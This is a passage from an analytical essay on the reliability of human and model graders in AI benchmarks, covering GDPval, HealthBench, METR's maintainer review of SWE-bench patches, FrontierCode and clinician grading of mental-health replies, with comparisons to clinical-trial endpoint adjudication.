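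| Share of comparisons the model should win | Average of individual verdicts | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% | 75% |
| 95% | 79% | 87% |

So a tie-break would have made little difference to the paper's main result, that experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as the human's or better. It would matter more for very weak or very strong models. But the 18% can't apply equally to every model, because then no model could score below 18%, and GPT-4o scored 12.5%. Graders must make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is obvious.

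When new experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they preferred its work in 23% of them. This doesn't show that the original graders were unfair to it, because ordinary disagreement predicts about the same figure. If two graders disagree on 29.2% of deliverables, then in half of these cases, or 14.6% of all deliverables, the first prefers the human's work and the second prefers the model's. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so a second look would reverse about 24% of those losses (14.6 out of 61). By the same reasoning, a second look at the 39% it won would have reversed about 37% of them (14.6 out of 39), and the two sets of reversals would have cancelled out, leaving the win rate where it was. Like the readjudication in PARAGON-HF, a review of the losses alone could change the total in only one direction.

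There may also be no right answer. Patwardhan and colleagues say that graders often considered subjective qualities such as structure, style and appearance, and two competent editors can want different things from the same article. In that case the average of individual verdicts is more useful than a committee's verdict, because it estimates the share of professionals who would prefer the model's work. A committee would turn a two-to-one split in preference into a unanimous verdict.

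Readers can't tell from the average alone whether a model clearly wins half the tasks and clearly loses the rest, or divides the graders on every task. An employer would use the two kinds of model very differently. Publishing how many deliverables got three, two, one or no votes would distinguish them without further grading.

### How style could reveal the author

OpenAI removed the models' names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that graders may have worked out which model they were reading. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

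Repetition may have given graders another clue to which deliverable was the human's. Each human deliverable had to be compared with 21 model deliverables, three from each of the seven models, and each comparison needed three graders. The 109-minute figure covers only each grader's first encounter with a task, which implies that some graders returned to the same tasks. A grader who saw one deliverable in two separate comparisons could conclude that it was the human's. Ranking several deliverables together would reduce this problem, but the paper doesn't report how often graders did so. It does report that the experts' items were not in random order.

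Recognising which work was the model's would matter only if it changed the grader's verdict. The graders knew the purpose of the project, and those who recognised the model's work might resent it or be impressed that a machine could do it. Suppose graders recognised the model's work in 60% of comparisons, and this turned one in ten of those verdicts from the model to the human. The model would lose six percentage points, so Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% would have been 53.6% without the bias. If an equal bias favoured the model, its score without the bias would have been 41.6%.

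Patwardhan and colleagues report no test of blinding. A good test would be to remove the dashes, first-person phrasing and names from a random half of the deliverables, without changing the substance, and see whether the win rates changed. Asking graders afterwards which deliverable they thought a model had produced would be simpler, but correct guesses wouldn't prove that they had recognized the model's style, because a grader who expects machines to do poor work may guess "model" when the work is poor.

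One experiment in the paper comes close to this, though OpenAI ran it for another purpose. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which made their origin obvious to anyone who had seen a few. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a long prompt telling it to avoid unusual characters, cut unnecessary text and inspect its files before submitting them, and also had it choose the best of four attempts. The black squares disappeared, serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the prompt raised the win rate by about five points. Some of that gain may have come from graders no longer recognising the model, but the files were also better, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

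This problem is harder to fix than a medical record that names the drug, where an endpoint office can black out the name without altering the evidence. A slide deck's layout may identify its author, but it is also part of what the client is paying for.

### The 2026 results and a new comparator

The scores in the original paper are now history. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues puts the top model at roughly 74% wins or ties against the human professionals, presenting this as an update of the experts' comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave these figures:

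| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The announcement doesn't state whether experts or an automated grader produced these numbers. This matters when comparing companies because OpenAI's original automated grader may have favoured its own models. The differences among the top models are also small. If OpenAI kept the design of nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, the standard error of each score is between 0.8 and 2.4 points, depending on how similar the nine verdicts on each task are. The 1.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 could well be due to chance.

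Counting ties as successes also raises the scores. If two equally good workers each win 40% of comparisons and tie on the other 20%, each has a "wins or ties" score of 60%, so a score of 50% would be below parity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows the share of outright wins by default and offers "wins or ties" as an option.

Experts preferred the human's work in only about 15% of GPT-5.5's comparisons, so the model would be well above parity with any plausible number of ties. This is close to the limit of what the method can measure. Experts who are wrong 18% of the time would prefer the human's work in 18% of comparisons even if the model's were always better. The error rate is probably lower when the difference in quality is large, and some mistakes are recorded as ties rather than losses. Still, at this level grader error may explain as many of the model's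 remaining losses as its weaknesses do.

The company Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, has since changed the comparator. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models work on OpenAI's tasks with web browsing and access to a computer's command line. Blind comparisons between deliverables then produce an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale,

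expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Artificial Analysis fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 and rates the others relative to it. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, which corresponds to beating the DeepSeek model in about 82% of comparisons. Meta's Muse Wonder Full has 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1856. With margins of about 25 points either way, these three are effectively level.

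The leaderboard doesn't name the grader, so the ratings may not reflect professional opinion. They also now compare models with other models instead of with people. Similarly, a trial comparing two new drugs can show which works better, but not whether either beats the old treatment. Using a model as the comparator makes it easier to distinguish strong models, which GDPval was becoming less able to do, but an employer can't tell from a rating of 1866 how the work compares with an accountant's. Artificial Analysis included the benchmark in its main index in April 2026, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it among the additional evaluations.

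OpenAI continues to use GDPval and has looked for outside evidence to check it against. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on December 2, examines whether businesses used its best models more for the kinds of work on which GDPval scores had improved. Across 19 types of department, the correlation between GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval and the growth in the models' share of usage was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). OpenAI concluded that benchmarks may help forecast usage but leave out other influences on it. With only 19 departments, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are also compatible with no relationship.

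## HealthBench: physicians and a model grading medical answers against a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, divides grading into small yes-or-no questions, whereas GDPval's graders judged which of two pieces of work was better overall. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. An automated grader checks the reply against a rubric for that conversation. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public reimplementation of the test, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and the rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria.

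### How the points add up

Each criterion describes something a reply might do and carries between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, a study of Google's AI summaries, give two examples. A reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria they used were penalties. The score is

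score of a reply = points for every criterion it meets / total positive points available

and a model's score is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

Inspect Evals illustrates this with a diabetic patient who is afraid of starting insulin:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor safety | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
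| Recommends asking a doctor about the dose | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 |

A reply that does the first four things and avoids the last two gets 22 out of 22. One that does the first four but invents clinical information gets 14, or 64%. That ranks it above an accurate reply that does only the first two, which gets 12, or 55%. In PARAGON-HF, by contrast, an admission had to meet every part of the definition, and extra symptoms couldn't make up for missing treatment.

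Adding up points also favours long replies, which have room to meet more criteria. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) gave a model extra medical training, which raised its HealthBench score from 39.4% to 49.3% but also made its replies about 56% longer. Adjusting for length reduced the gain from 10 points to 4.6. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored only 13%, according to Inspect Evals. A HealthBench score is therefore better read as a measure of how much a reply covers than as a comparison with what a competent doctor would write.

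### Shared criteria and criteria for one conversation

Physicians wrote most HealthBench criteria to apply to just one conversation. HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that recur across many conversations and cover general behaviour, such as sending a patient to emergency care, asking for missing information or expressing the right amount of doubt. A consensus criterion applies to a conversation only if most of the physicians who reviewed it for that conversation found it appropriate. OpenAI describes the resulting set of 3,671 conversations as validated by at least two physicians. These physicians agreed that the criterion was relevant, which is different from agreeing on whether a particular reply meets it.

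A grader can easily check whether a reply mentions antibiotics and viruses, but perhaps only one physician considered whether that criterion was sensible. A consensus criterion is harder to apply, because the grader has to decide whether a reply expresses enough doubt, but several physicians have endorsed each use of it.

### What a macro F1 of 0.709 means

OpenAI tested its automated grader, GPT-4.1, only on the consensus criteria, where it scored a macro F1 of 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the test data contain 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. The grades cover 29,511 pairs of one reply and one criterion, and exactly two physicians graded 94% of the pairs.

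F1 measures agreement on one verdict at a time:

F1 for a verdict = 2 × (times both gave it) / (times the grader gave it + times the physician gave it)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician: met | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Physician: not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
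| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The F1 for "met" is 2 × 70 / (80 + 80) = 0.875. The F1 for "not met" is 2 × 10 / (20 + 20) = 0.50. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.69. A grader that answered "met" every time would also agree with the physician on 80 pairs, but its F1 for "not met" would be zero and its macro F1 would be 0.44.

A macro F1 of 0.709 is less impressive than it looks, because chance agreement gives about 0.5 rather than zero. When the grader and the physician mark "met" equally often, kappa equals 2 × macro F1 − 1, so 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42.

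The physicians did no better. They disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs, and 77% of all their grades were "met". Two physicians giving random verdicts at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so the kappa between the real physicians was a little under 0.4.

### How a model can match physicians better than they match one another

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues repeated the test with a different grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698 against the individual physicians, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. Agnoli and colleagues reran GPT-4.1 on 3,000 randomly selected examples, and the model scored 0.707 and the physicians 0.681.

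This can happen if the model makes fewer random departures than a physician does from the verdict that most physicians would favour. Suppose each physician departs from it 15% of the time and the model 10% of the time. By the same calculation as for GDPval's graders, two physicians then agree on 74.5% of pairs, and the model and a physician agree on 78%.

Suppose the common view is wrong on 10% of pairs. A model that always reproduced that view would match 85% of the physicians' grades. A grader that was always right would rank lower on the test, matching only 78%, because it would disagree with most physicians on the pairs where the common view is wrong.

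So the results support using the model in place of one more physician, at least on the consensus criteria. They can't show that either the model or the physician is right, because that would require testing them on answers whose correct grades are already known.

### What makes the physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for causes of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered it by only 0.06 percentage points, so dismissing or retraining a few people would hardly help. The type of question mattered more:

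| Question, as a separate group of judgements classified it | Pairs on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| The medicine itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

RECORD's two committees likewise differed most over deaths with sparse records. Physicians seem to agree on how a reply should handle real medical uncertainty, but not on what to assume when a question leaves out the patient's age or medicines. Fuller questions would therefore raise agreement, though the classification in the table explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Fuller questions would also make it harder to test whether a model requests missing details.

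Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise in the grades. They treat as noise the 81.8% of variation that they attribute to the individual case, but some of it arises because some replies meet their criteria and others don't. The kappa of nearly 0.4 implies that two physicians' grades share almost 40% of the variation, and differences between criteria account for only 15.8%. Roughly a fifth of the total variation therefore comes from differences between replies that both physicians could see. We don't know how much of the rest is carelessness, because no physician graded the same pair twice.

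### The Japanese version and its further review

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, November 2026) adapts 79 of the conversations and their 1,022 criteria to Japanese health care. A language model drafted the changes and a specialist accepted or rewrote them. Two physicians who had not worked on the case then reviewed the rubric and, in the same sitting, graded a model's reply against it.

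The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. As a result, their total scores for the same reply differed by an average of 23.5 percentage points. Much of this difference averages out over many conversations, but one physician's score for one reply is a very rough measurement.

Hisada and colleagues had a group centred on their physician researchers review the disagreements and set the final verdicts. This is closer to an adjudication committee than anything in GDPval. All nine automated graders they tried matched the final verdicts better (F1 from 0.795 to 0.851) than the two physicians had matched each other (0.756).

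That comparison favors the models, because they had a cleaner standard to match. If the review always upheld one of the two physicians, each physician matched the final verdict on an average of about 88% of criteria (75.6% plus half of the rest). The best model grader's results imply that it matched about 85%. But this comparison favors the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the final ones.

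*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a fairer design. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics graded each reply without seeing one another's verdicts, and the researchers scored the automated grader against their majority verdict. They scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding when those two disagreed, so no physician's own verdict counted towards the standard. However, the rule for accepting the automated grader was looser. The grader passed if its confidence interval included the physicians' average, which is easier in a small study because the interval is wider.

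### Two groups of Chinese physicians

The largest comparison of this kind is in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese test with 2,500 cases and 30 yes-or-no criteria for each. Two separate groups of physicians graded the replies of 11 models to 250 cases, which gave 82,500 matched verdicts. The first group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and the second had 45 physicians who were more senior.

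Macro F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 for replies by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for those by DeepSeek V3.2. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low figures to replies that were often plausible but left warning signs or follow-up plans implicit. Staffing may be another explanation. The second group assigned the most physicians, between 21 and 31 each, to the four models with the highest agreement. The other seven had between 4 and 12, so one eccentric grader could affect a large share of the verdicts.

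If different people grade different models, a stricter group can also make its model look worse than the others. Trials avoid this problem by having the same blinded committee judge both treatment groups.

### Equal agreement, different scores

Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 as an automated grader. Its macro F1 was 0.779 against the first group of physicians and 0.738 against the second, about the same as the groups' agreement with each other. But it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the physicians. A grader can therefore agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other and still produce scores 14 to 17 percentage points lower than theirs.

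The same thing happens between automated graders. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemma to grade replies by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and compared the results with the scores that OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1:

| Part of HealthBench | GPT-4.1 as grader | Gemma as grader |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 53.0% | 59.9% |
| The 1,000 hardest | 22.8% | 34.4% |
| Consensus criteria only | 90.6% | 84.2% |

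The replies came from separate runs, but the grader is the more likely cause of the difference, because Gemma's scores on the first two rows were higher than even OpenAI's results for the same model when it reasoned for longer. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria and more lenient on the criteria for a single conversation, so no single correction can convert one grader's scores into the other's.

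OpenAI's test of its grader could not have revealed this leniency, because the test left out the conversation-specific criteria, which make up most of the rubrics. An audit sample of those criteria would check for it. Until somebody collects one, HealthBench scores are comparable only when the same grader produced them.

### One whole rubric or separate criteria?

HealthBench's grader considers one criterion at a time. But *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, found that models usually graded more accurately when they received a whole rubric and gave one overall score. The table shows how far the scores from a larger and a smaller model were from the experts' score on average, as a percentage of the scale.

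| Task | GPT-4.1, whole | GPT-4.1, split | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School pupils' essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| Answers to biology questions | 12.0 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Logs of AI agents ordering DNA | 3.8 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 13.1 |

"Split" covers two different methods. For the essays and the harmful requests, a language model broke a general rubric into smaller criteria, and a program chose their weights using artificial examples. The poor results may be due more to those criteria and weights than to separate grading. For the harmful requests, the experts' score was a count of three people's yes-or-no votes, so a weighted sum of partial successes may have been the wrong kind of score to compare with it.

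For the two biology tasks, the grader checked each rubric item separately and added up the results, which is close to HealthBench's method. On the DNA task, using the whole rubric worked better for all five models. On the biology questions, it worked better for the two larger models and worse for the three smaller ones, but there were only 48 answers and the confidence intervals overlap. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once.

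None of the tasks was medical, and all five models are now old. The study is a good reason to try the simple method first, but it doesn't show that HealthBench should abandon separate criteria. Unlike an overall score, separate verdicts also let a physician see which point a reply missed.

### A rubric compared with an endpoint definition

A rubric serves the same purpose as a trial's endpoint definition, but a trial applies one definition to every patient, while most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. An adjudication committee that uses a confusing definition hundreds of times will probably notice the problem, whereas a mistake in a criterion used for only one conversation can go unnoticed.

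Hisada and colleagues found many such mistakes. More than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics and had nothing to do with Japan. One criterion took away 8 points for correct first aid. Another rubric gave 7 points for recommending that a medication be stopped and took away 10 for the same advice, so no reply could get full marks. Hisada and colleagues blame such contradictions on several physicians writing criteria for one conversation without reconciling them, whereas the people who write a charter have to agree on one text.

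Rubrics also contain local assumptions. One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its translated rubric gave credit for Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 replies in Japanese included them, but 48 met the criterion once it specified Japan's number, 119. When Hisada and colleagues graded identical replies under both versions, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when they regraded unchanged criteria. The average score across models rose by less than three points, and the ranking stayed much the same. As in ADVANCE, many verdicts could change with little effect on the overall comparison.

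A trial fixes its endpoint definition before the first patient enrols, but the Japanese physicians could revise a criterion while grading a reply against it, so the reply may have influenced the standard. Zheng and colleagues had three models answer their cases, then removed the cases on which the combined score exceeded 50%. This keeps the test difficult, but it resembles choosing a trial's patients after seeing how they responded to treatment. It also disadvantages those three models, because cases they failed by bad luck stay in the test. The rubrics were at least final before GPT-5.1 graded anything.

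A medical rubric has to be updated as guidelines change. The Japanese version already depends on blood pressure guidelines from 2025 and a vaccination policy for 2026. If researchers date each version of the rubric and keep the models' replies, they can grade old and new models under the same version. Duke similarly applied newer definitions to RECORD's old events.

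## Software maintainers judging AI code: measuring the graders with known items

The HealthBench studies compared graders with one another, but known items, whose quality is already established, can show how strict the graders are. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had software experts review AI-written code mixed with human-written code that their projects had already accepted.

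The experts were maintainers, the programmers who run an open-source project and decide which proposed changes to merge into its official code. The proposed changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in 12 projects. An AI system writes a change to fix each problem, and a program runs tests on the change. A score of 60% means that 60% of the changes passed the tests, not that 60% were fit to merge.

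### How the maintainers reviewed the code

METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Together they covered 95 of the 500 problems. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged.

The maintainers either accepted each change or requested revisions. They gave their main reason for any rejection and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how close the change was to being mergeable. METR told them that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. Because the code was an old version, the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI systems.

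### What a 68% acceptance rate measures

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, although their own projects had merged all of them. They may have been stricter than the original reviewers, or their decisions may be noisy, so that a borderline change passes one day and fails another.

The progress ratings suggest that many of these decisions were close. On average, the maintainers rated the merged changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. At least half of the ones they rejected must therefore have been near misses by their estimate.

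Noise alone could produce a figure like 68%. Suppose two reviewers each accept half of all proposed changes and agree on 70% of them. Both then accept 35% of the changes, so the second reviewer accepts 70% of those the first accepted. The known items were in the study because an earlier reviewer had accepted them, and a second opinion on cases selected this way tends to be less favourable, as it was for patients who had just qualified for the mesalamine trial.

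METR divided the scikit-learn changes at random between two maintainers, and the other projects had only one maintainer each. It could have separated strictness from noise by having two maintainers review the same change, or one maintainer review it twice.

### Dividing by the baseline

METR corrects for both strictness and noise by treating 68% as a perfect score:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of AI changes accepted / share of merged human changes accepted

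It counts every AI change that failed the tests as rejected. The published gaps imply that, averaged over the five models, about 57.6% of the AI changes passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 22.7%. Dividing 22.7 by 0.68 gives 33.4%, which narrows the gap between the tests and the maintainers from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2.

News coverage did not always make this distinction. LeadDev reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the test-passing changes, depending on the model, but those figures are from before the division. After it, the average rejection rate is about 42%, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

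METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, which comes from only 47 changes. Including it would raise the standard error of the gap from 2.7 points to about 4.3 and give a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 33 points. The gap is clearly real, but its size is less certain than METR reported.

### What the division assumes

The colitis model shows what the division leaves out. If maintainers sometimes accept changes that they should reject, then

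share worth merging = (share accepted − false-accept rate) / (acceptance rate for good changes − false-accept rate)

This is the older correction that Chen and colleagues compared with prediction-powered inference. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automated graders. METR's division is the special case where the false-accept rate is zero. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that passed the tests, so other false-accept rates would give these results:

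| False-accept rate | Test-passing AI changes worth merging | Gap between tests and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (METR's assumption) | 58% | 24 points |
| 10% | 51% | 28 points |
| 20% | 40% | 34 points |
| 30% | 25% | 43 points |

A rate of zero is unlikely if the baseline reflects noise, because noise usually changes decisions in both directions. In the example of the two equally strict reviewers, the second accepts 30% of the changes the first rejected.

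Studies of AI code that projects have really merged also suggest that maintainers let faulty changes through:

- *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen met the study's standard for an improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse.
- *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects.
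- Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran a code analysis tool on 1,210 merged AI bug fixes and concluded that merging is not a reliable sign of quality.

METR's paid reviewers may have looked more carefully than maintainers usually do, but they presumably made some mistakes of this kind. METR could have measured how often by adding known bad items, such as good changes with a bug inserted. Because it didn't, its correction probably makes the AI systems look better than they were.

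The division also assumes that maintainers treat good AI changes and good human changes alike. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that an automated grader's error rates, measured once, can be used for several models only if the grader makes the same errors on all of them. METR applied a rate measured on human code to five AI models. It acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised changes already in their project, or guessed from the style that an AI had written others, as GDPval's graders could. If maintainers had recognised none of the merged changes and accepted only 60% of them, the gap would be about 20 points instead of 24.

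### Why the maintainers rejected AI changes

The maintainers rejected some test-passing changes for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking other code in the project or not solving the reported problem. The last two reasons suggest that the tests missed real bugs, although the maintainers could not run the usual checks and may sometimes have been wrong.

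The reasons for failure changed as the models improved. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of accepted changes hardly rose, but many failures were now due only to poor code quality rather than failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, a difference that test scores alone would not have shown.

METR compared the AI systems' first attempts with human work that had usually been revised after feedback. Poor quality is often easy to fix once a reviewer points it out, but the AI systems had no chance to revise. METR therefore does not conclude that they were incapable of writing mergeable code.

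Real projects do allow revision, and they merge a larger share of AI changes. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of 33,596 changes by five AI agents, the published counts imply that projects merged 71%. The rate ranged from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. But people choose which AI changes to submit, and many are easy. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes and 64% of fixes. Not every unmerged change is bad, since *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that workflow and timing were also among the reasons.

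### Few maintainers and old models

With four maintainers, one person's standards can strongly affect the results. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The pytest maintainer may have been unusually strict, or the project's tests may have been unusually weak. There were too few known items to tell which. With about 12 per maintainer, the margin of error on one person's acceptance rate is about 26 points either way.

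METR also had little evidence about changes that failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 of them, covering 27 problems, and METR found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. METR did not choose these changes at random, and the sample was so small that the true share of such problems could be as high as 19%, which would close about half of the gap. METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient after seeing several attempts at the same problem.

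The maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

All five models are now old, and so is the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on its problems or solutions. Newer AI code seems to be better. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that 80% of the changes submitted to SwiftTerm, a terminal software project, now involve AI, and writes that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to "the right ballpark" within about a year. This is one maintainer's impression,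 and nobody seems to have repeated METR's blinded comparison with current models.

### Repeated cases in clinical trials

The closest equivalent in trials is to resubmit decided cases and see whether the adjudicators reach the same verdict. The FDA's *Developing Medical Imaging Drug and Biological Products Part 3* has a section on assessing variation between readers and within one reader. The PURSUIT, RECORD and PLATO trials all re-read a sample of cases. POINT had no process for doing so, which *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* acknowledges as a limitation.

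Like PLATO's re-read cases, this check can't detect a bias that the adjudicators repeat. METR's merged changes had already been judged outside the study, so grading them could reveal a shift in standards as well as noise, but not how much of each. METR also mixed them into the ordinary work, whereas *CHARITY* gave its adjudicators test cases only in training.

The second review of the sitagliptin trial tested both rejections and confirmations, whereas METR's known items tested graders in only one direction. According to *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)*, a new committee re-read all the major cardiovascular events that the first committee had rejected and a random sample of about 10% of those it had confirmed. A software study could test both directions by including changes that projects had rejected for clear faults as well as changes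 they had merged.

### FrontierCode: writing the standard down first

METR's method is slow because a maintainer must read every change. Some later benchmarks instead record maintainers' requirements once and check changes against them automatically. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements from maintainers' past reviews into tests, such as a check that older programs still work after a change. It has 303 tasks from 75 projects.

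FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, relies more on the maintainers themselves. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them merging a change, and lesser points of quality. Tests and a language model then check each AI change against these criteria. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

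The maintainers tested each rubric on known items. They wrote a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to see whether it would pass, a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail, and four of different quality to check that the scores spread out. This is more thorough than METR's one-sided baseline, but the maintainers used the results to repair the rubrics. A repaired rubric will handle those items correctly, so they can't show how often it misjudges new changes. To measure that, maintainers would have to review a fresh sample of AI changes without seeing the scores, and Lu and colleagues report no such comparison.

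One task is to write a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program behaves correctly, but the warning could be split between two places if somebody later changes where the function sends its output. Under the rubric, this is a blocker. METR's results suggest that another maintainer of the same project might have let it pass. Automated grading with the rubric removes much of the noise between reviews, but it also makes one maintainer's close call a permanent rule.

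Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. These are some of the scores on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

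SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models compared. Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria together, so it's impossible to tell from the scores which change caused the drop.

Cognition also checked the solutions the projects had merged and often found subtle flaws. In 80% of the new tasks, its reference solution differs from the merged change, up from 60% in the first version. METR's maintainers may therefore have been right about some of the merged changes they rejected.

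Cognition has not published a score for the merged changes. That score would give FrontierCode a human baseline, which METR's study had. Claude Opus 5.5 would be at about three-quarters of the human level if the merged changes averaged 60% under the same rubrics, but at less than half if they averaged 95%.

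## Mental-health responses: clinicians grading without an agreed right answer

METR could test its maintainers on code their own projects had already merged. Clinicians who grade a chatbot's reply to a person in distress have no comparable set of settled cases. They rarely learn what the person did next, and two competent clinicians may want different things from the same reply. AI companies still rely on these grades to judge whether a new model is safer than the last.

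### OpenAI's clinicians

In October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model, then GPT-5, to respond better to users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, were considering suicide or self-harm, or had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal replies or gave general advice, while psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from different models.

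OpenAI defined good and bad replies in guides it calls taxonomies, which outside experts reviewed. For example, the model should steer people towards crisis lines and real-world relationships, and should not affirm delusions. OpenAI doesn't say whether graders had to apply the taxonomies or could use their own judgement, so it is hard to know what the graders' agreement measures.

The clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. OpenAI's headline reduction of 65 to 80% came from its estimates for real ChatGPT traffic, compared with an earlier version of GPT-5.

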